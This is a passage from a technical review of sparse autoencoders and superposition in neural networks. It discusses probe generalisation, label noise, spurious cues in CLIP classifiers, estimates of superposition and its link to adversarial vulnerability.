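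The linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes with about 20 SAE units were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the shifted set. Probes with a single SAE unit couldn't fit the training examples. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe using a few meaningful units would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns than one using every activation.

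The linear probe generalised almost perfectly, so an SAE probe could hardly have done better on this test. The linear probe's inputs were the model's raw activations, whose individual dimensions are unlikely to be monosemantic. Polysemantic units therefore needn't make a classifier fragile, because the classifier can combine many of them into a direction that tracks the right concept.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

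In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results. They looked for SAE units in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them, to choose the units, and each SAE probe used only one unit. On new SQuAD questions, the best units were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%.

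The results on four other datasets varied widely:

- On IDK, which has questions in a similar style, a few of the best units matched the linear probe.
- On equations, where the question is unanswerable if a variable has no given value, several units and the linear probe did well.
- On questions about the ages of celebrities and of unknown people, some units did well but the linear probe did badly.
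- On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the SAE units did badly.

The SAE contained good units for the yes-or-no and celebrity questions, but different units did best on SQuAD. Combining several units raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single unit on the other datasets. Part of the difficulty was therefore choosing the right units, because examples from one dataset don't show which units will still work on another.

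### Why SAE units fail on new data

For one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English texts, then tested it on French ones. The table gives the AUC of four SAE units, with descriptions that a language model wrote from texts that activated them.

| What the unit responds to | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
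| Technical terms in computing, engineering and science | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Places within a house, such as upstairs or the kitchen | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Objects and materials in scientific experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The living-room unit separates the English texts perfectly but is not much better than guessing on the French ones, where the unit for laboratory equipment scores slightly higher. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, this unit responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The unit may well be monosemantic, but it responds to something narrower than the concept of a living room.

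Misleading units caused less of the damage. For three tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight units by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant unit raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, and didn't help in the third. The losses from the shift were much larger than these gains.

SAE units aren't always this narrow. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. They found many units that respond to the same concept in several languages. A unit for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

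But one of their main checks was whether the concept is present when a unit is active. The living-room unit could pass that check even if it were inactive on every French example. A robust classifier also needs the unit to be active whenever the concept is present.

Another cause of failure is that an SAE only approximates the activations it rebuilds. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations. To measure the effect of such losses, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations, which could use information from every SAE unit instead of at most 20. The table shows how far this probe's AUC fell below that of the probe on the original activations.

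| SAE | Training data | New data, same sources | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss is about 27 times as large on shifted data as on new data from the same sources. One possible reason is that several cues agree on familiar data, so a probe can do without one of them. If the others stop working after a shift, the probe may need the missing one.

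*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why SAEs lose information. In one example, two features share a dimension in opposite directions, like "cat" and "car" in the toy model. If their values are 1.0 and 0.8, the dimension's activation is 0.2, and the best SAE in the paper's analysis returns 0.2 for one feature and 0 for the other. If only one feature is active, the SAE recovers it exactly. The paper proves that full recovery is guaranteed when features are extremely sparse, but not in general. So when a shift causes features to occur together that rarely did in training, SAE units can be wrong for the same reason as the model's original units.

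Even a perfect SAE might do worse in these comparisons, because a concept like "harmful intent" could be a combination of many simpler features. A probe with 20 units couldn't represent it fully, but a linear probe on all the activations could. A reader made this argument in a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, who led the 113-dataset study, and Smith and colleagues also consider this possible. The poor results are therefore evidence against classifiers that use a few SAE units, but weaker evidence about monosemantic features in general.

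### Wrong labels in small and large models

Zhang and colleagues found that adding an SAE to a small image model raised its accuracy by 11.5 points when 90% of the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found no comparable benefit in Gemma. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and compared logistic regression on raw activations with a probe on 128 SAE units. On average, the SAE probe was no better at any noise level.

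The noise levels are hard to compare. In the image experiment, the correct label was still 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. A yes-or-no task has the same ratio when only about 8% of its labels are wrong, and its labels contain no information when 50% are wrong.

The SAE probes also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier all 2,048 SAE units. Kantamneni and colleagues selected 128 of about 16,000 units, and they had to select them with the noisy labels. If the two answers are equally common, flipping a fraction η of the labels at random shrinks the expected difference between a unit's two averages to

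(1 − 2η) × the true difference

At 40% label noise, a useful unit stands out only a fifth as much as with correct labels, so irrelevant units are more likely to be selected.

Reconstruction error may also explain part of the difference. With correct labels, Zhang and colleagues' SAE lowered accuracy by less than a point, so even modest protection against noise was enough to put it ahead. The SAE probes on Gemma were already behind with correct labels.

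The strength of the baseline also matters. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned the penalty that keeps the logistic regression's weights small. This penalty reduces overfitting, which may be all the SAE did in the image model, so an SAE may add little once the penalty is well chosen. Repeating the image experiment with the penalty tuned separately for each set of features would show how much of the gain remains.

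Subhash and Josh report that several of their early gains disappeared in this way. When they compared the best test scores, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but they couldn't tell in advance from validation data which method to choose. SAE probes also looked better when given the whole text instead of its last token (a word or part of a word), winning 19.6% of the comparisons instead of 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline also used the whole text.

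Model size could also matter, since a large model may already represent many concepts along directions that are easy to find with a linear probe. But the two studies also differ in type of data, SAE and baseline, so we can't tell how much size contributes. Training classifiers on CLIP's activations and on SAE units from the same layer, with the same wrong ImageNet labels, would be a closer comparison.

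One result on Gemma does favour an SAE unit, and it involves real labelling errors. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. A single SAE unit that responds to ungrammatical text matched the majority vote about as often as logistic regression did overall, but considerably more often on the sentences whose labels were apparently wrong. It must therefore have done somewhat worse on the rest. A classifier with one unit has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes, which may explain both differences. The majority vote is an imperfect standard, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

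### Removing a misleading cue

In all these tests, the probes had to generalise without human help. SAE units could also help a person correct a classifier, as DUNE's subunits might.

Suppose a unit's activation is *c* + *g*, where *c* is 1 if a picture shows a cow and *g* is 1 if it shows grass. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass, and pictures without cows contain no grass. The table compares this mixed unit with two separate units, one for each concept.

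| Picture | Mixed unit | Separate units, after training | Separate units, grass switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Cat indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Empty meadow | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The mixed unit has the same activation for a cow on a beach and for an empty meadow, so no weight or cut-off applied to it can separate the two images. Switching it off would remove both the grass and the cow. Another unit in the layer may hold the missing information. If that unit's activation is *c* − *g*, adding the two gives 2*c*. But nothing in training favors this sum when cows and grass always appear together, and a person inspecting two polysemantic units might not notice it.

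Separate units don't fix the mistake on their own. Because *c* and *g* are always equal in training, a linear classifier that starts with zero weights ends up with equal weights on both (½ each in the table), so it still confuses the beach with the meadow. The separation helps only when somebody recognises the grass unit and switches it off. SAE units can therefore be useful for correcting a classifier even if they don't generalise any better unaided.

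In 2024, Marks and co-workers applied this idea to biased profession data with a method called SHIFT. If every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier may learn gender instead of profession. With SHIFT, a person inspects the SAE units that influence the classifier and switches off those unrelated to the task. The method doesn't require biographies of male nurses. Kantamneni and colleagues count this among the few cases where SAEs have helped with a practical task, but note that each of these studies examines a single example in detail.

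SAE units can also reveal misleading cues in the data before anyone relies on the classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Smith and colleagues found a question-mark unit that separated harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before training their final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's result of 0.999.

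People can find some of these cues without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary logistic regression over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and found that punctuation scored highest. Subhash and Josh say that SAE units made such problems much easier to find, and doubt that the simpler method would work if the misleading cue were only the second or third most important.

### Misleading cues in CLIP

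Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for such cues in CLIP. They trained SAEs with 30,000 units on the output of the last transformer block of several CLIP vision transformers. To estimate how much a unit contributes to an image's score for a class, they used

contribution ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

where *a* is the unit's activation and *y* is the score. This approximates how much the score would fall if one switched the unit off. They then looked for images outside a class that still scored highly for it, and for units that contributed far more to those scores than they do for real members of the class.

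They found over 220 failures of this kind. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from text in the image or from objects that often appear alongside the class. Zero-shot classifiers were more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers trained on the same image embeddings, but less robust to ambiguous words and text in the image. Both use the same image encoder, so its polysemanticity can't explain the difference.

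In 2025, Joseph and co-workers suppressed SAE units inside CLIP's vision transformer. Suppressing a unit there changes the image embedding, so it can affect every classifier that uses the embedding.

Dreyer and colleagues corrected a classifier instead. They trained it on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images, to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Two of the SAE units that contributed most responded to red or pink backgrounds, which the classifier treated as a sign that the lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, its accuracy changed sharply:

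| Lesion | Original images | With added red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |

To correct this, they estimated the embedding direction corresponding to one of the red units. They added random amounts of that direction to the training embeddings, which made redness a poor predictor of the label, and trained a new classifier. Adding red then lowered its accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The new classifier used the full embedding rather than the SAE's approximation, so it avoided the information loss that Smith and colleagues measured.

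The researchers tested this correction by recolouring images, so we don't know whether it would help with photographs from another clinic. Redness isn't always misleading, since some melanomas are red or pink. In the corrected classifier, the red unit counted as evidence for melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the unit responds to the lesion. If it responds to both the lesion and the background, it is a mixed unit like the one for cows and grass, and switching it off would remove a useful sign of cancer along with the misleading one.

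## Why do toy models not settle the question for large pretrained models?

Whether superposition helps or harms a toy model under distribution shift depends on which features share dimensions and how often those features occur together. Nobody knows either of these things for a pretrained model such as CLIP, so we can't tell whether the toy results predict that superposition would help or harm it.

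### What each kind of study can measure

| | Toy model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The experimenter chooses them | Unknown, so researchers test labelled concepts or SAE units |
| How often features are active | The experimenter sets it | Researchers can count labels, but only for labelled concepts |
| Importance of each feature | The experimenter sets it in the loss | Unknown |
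| Feature directions | Columns of the weight matrix | Estimates from probes or SAEs |
| Overlap between features | Exact | Only as good as the estimated directions |
| Natural shifts | No real images to test | Accuracy on real drawings and photographs |

In a toy study, the experimenter can also change the amount of superposition without changing the width of the layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. They made each feature active on between 10% and 100% of inputs, depending on the network. They then measured

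features per dimension = (‖*W*₁‖² + … + ‖*W*₁₀₀‖²) / 20

where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. A stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's has a length near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. The rarer the features, the more of them each dimension held. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition like this in a real network.

A toy model has no equivalent of a change from photographs to drawings, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as a shift. The usual toy model also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent the months of the year as a circle in two dimensions.

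Crabbé and colleagues measured accuracy on real shifted images in pretrained models that people use. But unlike researchers who work with toy models, they couldn't change how many features a layer stores while keeping everything else the same.

### Why a high concept count doesn't establish superposition

OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/16 encodes 702 of Broden's concepts in a layer with 512 dimensions. Having more concepts than dimensions is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it, because a layer with 512 orthogonal features could give the same count.

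One reason is that a single feature can pass the test for several related labels, such as "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". If each of 512 orthogonal features accounted for 1.4 labels on average, the layer would encode about 700 concepts with no overlap between feature directions.

Uncorrelated concepts would give better evidence. Suppose we predict each concept from a weighted sum of the layer's neurons, and *R*² is the share of the concept's variance that the best prediction explains. A bound that Shi and colleagues give for linear readouts implies that the *R*² values for uncorrelated concepts can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. If the 702 concepts were uncorrelated, their average *R*² could be at most 512/702, or about 0.73. A nonlinear decoder that recovered all of them much more accurately would show that the layer contains superposition.

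Average precision can't show whether a unit stores one concept or several. For example, suppose the toy unit *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ stores "cat" and "car" in opposite directions, and cats and cars each appear independently in 5% of pictures. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for such a unit, the best linear prediction of "cat" has an *R*² of 0.5, while a ReLU gives about 0.95. On equal numbers of pictures with and without cats, the average precision is about 0.98, so the unit easily passes the CLIP study's test for "cat", as would a unit that stores only cats.

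Sorting the pictures in reverse order would reveal the cars, but finding two concepts this way wouldn't prove superposition. A unit that stores a single feature, the brightness of a scene, could seem to represent "day" in one order and "night" in the other.

Another problem is that the singular vectors Crabbé and colleagues tested are always at right angles to one another, whatever the layer contains. As in the rotation example, each vector can pick up several features even if the features' own directions don't overlap. To detect superposition, researchers would have to estimate each feature's direction, measure the angles between these directions, and show that a single decoder recovers all the features.

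Training can also put several features on one unit by accident, and some concepts may be readable without any training. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and co-workers that, in a one-layer network with suitable random weights, a linear readout can tell whether any given pair of features is present, although the network was never trained to detect pairs. They also cite Bolukbasi and co-workers, who found in 2021 that the examples that most activate a random direction share a theme about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. Counting Broden concepts in an untrained image encoder would show how much of CLIP's count comes from training.

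### What researchers know about trained networks

The best evidence for overlapping features comes from a network's output layer, where researchers can read the directions from the weights. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) note that a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. The class directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other. The same is true of zero-shot classifiers built from 512-dimensional CLIP models, though not necessarily of OpenAI's CLIP ResNet50, which has 1,024 dimensions.

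Superposition also requires that a decoder can recover the features, and a classifier that often confuses two classes may fail this condition. Some of the overlap would probably remain in a wider layer. The directions for "tabby cat" and "Persian cat" are likely to be similar because the animals are similar, not because the layer lacks space.

A toy model of superposition predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/width, and Shi and colleagues report that open language models roughly follow this pattern. But their analysis treats each token as a feature and covers only the output layer.

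For inner layers, researchers have to estimate the features first. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, some decoder predicts the feature better than guessing. At the highest, an explanation of the network correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Concept probing supports claims at only the lowest two levels, which concern whether a concept can be read from the network. Interference depends on the angles between feature directions, so testing the toy models' predictions requires at least the third level, where researchers have identified those directions. Barez and colleagues similarly warn about what one can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

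A unit that looks the same in a small and a large network may also matter much less in the large one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, removing a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

### Estimating superposition with SAEs

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. They train an SAE on a layer with *N* neurons and calculate each SAE unit's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. They then compute

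*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

and call *F* the number of effective features. If *F*/*N* is above 1, they conclude that the layer is in superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four units. If the units have equal shares of the activation, *F* is 4 and the layer has two effective features per neuron. If one unit has 70% and the others have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6, or 1.3 per neuron.

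In toy models, the estimates correlated strongly with the true values (*r* = 0.94). Training with dropout lowered the number of effective features, which fits the argument that redundancy uses up capacity that could store other features.

But *F* measures how evenly activation is spread over SAE units, which can differ from the number of features the network stores. In the uneven example, four independent features would still need four dimensions to avoid interference, even though *F* is only 2.6. *F* can also be too high. If an SAE splits one dog feature into units for several breeds, *F* rises even though the network is the same. Bereska and colleagues found that the estimate stabilises as the SAE grows, given suitable regularisation, but a stable estimate can still measure something other than the number of stored features.

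### Does superposition make networks vulnerable to attack?

One prediction from toy models is that superposition should make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. An attacker can slightly change many features that interfere with the one being read, and the small effects add up to a large error. Researchers have tested this prediction in both toy models and large pretrained models.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to apply this to real networks because adversarial attacks have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

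Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with stronger attacks and found the same trend, except for a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features as opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they trained toy networks on attacked inputs, which made the networks more robust and lowered the number of features per dimension. The networks were often more robust than expected from that number, so the arrangement of features probably matters too.

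Stevinson and colleagues worked out which attacks should succeed. In their toy task, a network receives evidence for several classes, passes it through a narrow layer and picks the class with the most evidence. If the matrix *E* maps the input to the narrow layer and *w*ₐ is the direction that reads class *a*, the most effective small change for turning class *b* into class *a* is proportional to

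*E*ᵀ(*w*ₐ − *w*_b)

Gradient-based attacks closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, the class directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two neurons, raising the number of classes from two to eight lowered accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%. The layer's width didn't change, so it can't explain the drop.

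They then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions. The overlap values seem to come from separate training runs with nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

| Neurons in the narrow layer | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Under attack | On corrupted images |
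|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Part of the toy result carried over. In the narrowest layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted well which other class scores an attack would raise or lower, with a correlation of 0.89. In a wider layer with ten neurons, the correlation was only 0.16.

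But the ten-neuron network, which had a neuron for every class, was still easy to attack. Reducing the overlap to a fifth raised accuracy under attack by only about two points. As a share of clean accuracy, the two-neuron network kept more under attack (20%) than the ten-neuron network did (15%). Overlap between class directions therefore influences the form of an attack, but it can't be the main reason these attacks succeed. The cause might be interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

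Pretraining also changed how the class directions were arranged. In networks trained only on CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs were close together in every run. Stevinson and colleagues then added the same kind of narrow layer to a vision transformer pretrained on more than 14 million images. This network labelled nearly every image correctly, and its class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs. They suggest that networks place the classes they confuse close together, and the pretrained network confused almost none. A small network trained from scratch can therefore be a poor guide to the geometry of a pretrained one, even with the same classes.

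### Two estimates that disagree

Gorton and Lewis studied how adversarial training changes superposition in real networks by comparing ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are easier to reconstruct when a layer stores fewer features with less overlap.

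They also found that attacked images activate more SAE units than clean ones. In the last stage of one network, clean images activated 126 units on average, images with a weak, one-step attack activated 128, and images with a strong, multi-step attack activated 351. This fits the idea that attackers use many features at once, but an SAE may also need more units to reconstruct any activation unlike those it was trained on.

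Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the SAE's error. Adversarial training might also lower it by removing detail from the activations. If the activations vary in fewer dimensions, an SAE can rebuild them more easily, even if the remaining features overlap just as much.

With their measure, Bereska and colleagues found instead that adversarial training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity. The number fell when the task was hard or capacity was limited. They saw this pattern in several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on small image datasets.

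The two studies may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is a hard task for a ResNet18, so Bereska and colleagues would also expect fewer features there. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis were also short of capacity, with 100 features for 20 neurons. An increase in effective features also needn't mean more superposition, because a layer can gain features and still have fewer features than neurons. Even so, the increase shows a network can become more robust without representing fewer features.

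### Why adversarial robustness isn't robustness to natural shifts

Even a firm link between superposition and adversarial attacks wouldn't tell us how superposition affects natural shifts. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.1, always in the direction that raises the "cat" reading, raises it by

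100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the same features change by the same amount but with random signs, the reading typically changes by

√100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05

Natural shifts aren't random, but nobody chose them to fool a particular network, so there is no reason to expect the worst case.

Adversarial tests also don't measure the possible benefit of superposition. An attack doesn't change what a picture shows, so features that were useless before the attack stay useless. When what the pictures show does change, a layer may do better because it stored a feature that its training task rarely needed.

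The CIFAR-10 networks suggest that robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to natural shifts can differ. The networks varied in how much their class directions overlapped in the last layer, but each kept between 85% and 87% of its clean accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects. These corruptions are artificial, but they are closer to natural shifts than attacks are. In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, lowering class selectivity also had opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness.

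CLIP models are easy to attack despite their robustness to natural shifts. Stevinson and colleagues generated 10,000 successful attacks on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on DataComp images. When they added random noise to the original images instead, the model still labelled 98% of them correctly.

### Interference in language models

Researchers have found interference between seemingly unrelated features in language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, to find pairs of SAE units with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Pushing the model's activations along one unit's direction made words associated with the other unit more likely, and the effect was stronger when the directions overlapped more.

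Some of the same features overlapped in both small models, and interventions based on these overlaps also changed the output of much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in the expected direction. This would be surprising if each model had paired its features at random. One explanation, from toy models, is that training data with the same patterns of co-occurrence lead to similar arrangements of features. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their toy networks strongly correlated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with only 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

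Still, some of these pairs may have a connection that is missing from their descriptions, because Gong and colleagues judged whether units were related by comparing short descriptions that a language model had written. They later looked for less obvious relationships and could explain only a minority of the pairs.

When Gong and colleagues derived the intervention from individual words instead of SAE directions, the effects were about ten times as large but no longer depended much on how much the SAE directions overlapped. All of these are deliberate interventions, so they don't show how much interference occurs when a model reads an unfamiliar kind of text.

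### Experiments that could join the two scales

Stevinson and colleagues came close to combining the two kinds of study by controlling the width of a layer in image classifiers trained on real images. But they controlled overlap only between classes and didn't test natural shifts.

Shi and colleagues describe another intermediate design, in which Kong and co-workers (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones without changing the number of nonzero weights. This lowered polysemanticity and raised accuracy on small logic tasks, and also improved classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings. However, splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, so the benefit may not depend on separating particular features.

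A more direct test could use semi-synthetic pictures. A program would paste photographs of 200 objects onto various backgrounds, so researchers would know which objects were in each picture and could control how often any two appeared together. For example, kitchen objects and garden objects would never appear in the same training picture. The researchers would then train several versions of the same image encoder, each with a last layer of a different width.

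The toy test with animals and buildings could be repeated with photographs of kitchen and garden objects. Photographs that combine the two would show how much harm interference does, and photographs with more garden objects but no kitchen objects would show whether storing extra features helps. Drawings of the same objects would add a natural shift, which toy models can't represent.

The encoder would still learn some unplanned features, such as the edges of the pasted objects. A narrow layer also has less capacity, which could itself lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers could keep the width fixed and vary the number of objects, as Stevinson and colleagues did with classes.

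To get results that are more relevant to CLIP, researchers could train mid-sized CLIP models on the same captioned images, with the same backbone but several embedding widths between 128 and 1,024. They would estimate the directions of a fixed set of concepts in each model, measure how much those directions overlap, and compare effective robustness on all five shifted test sets. Several training runs at each width would show how much of any difference was due to chance. If overlap changed severalfold while effective robustness stayed the same, superposition in the last layer would be unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness. The experiment couldn't rule out an effect of superposition in earlier layers, because those would keep their usual width.
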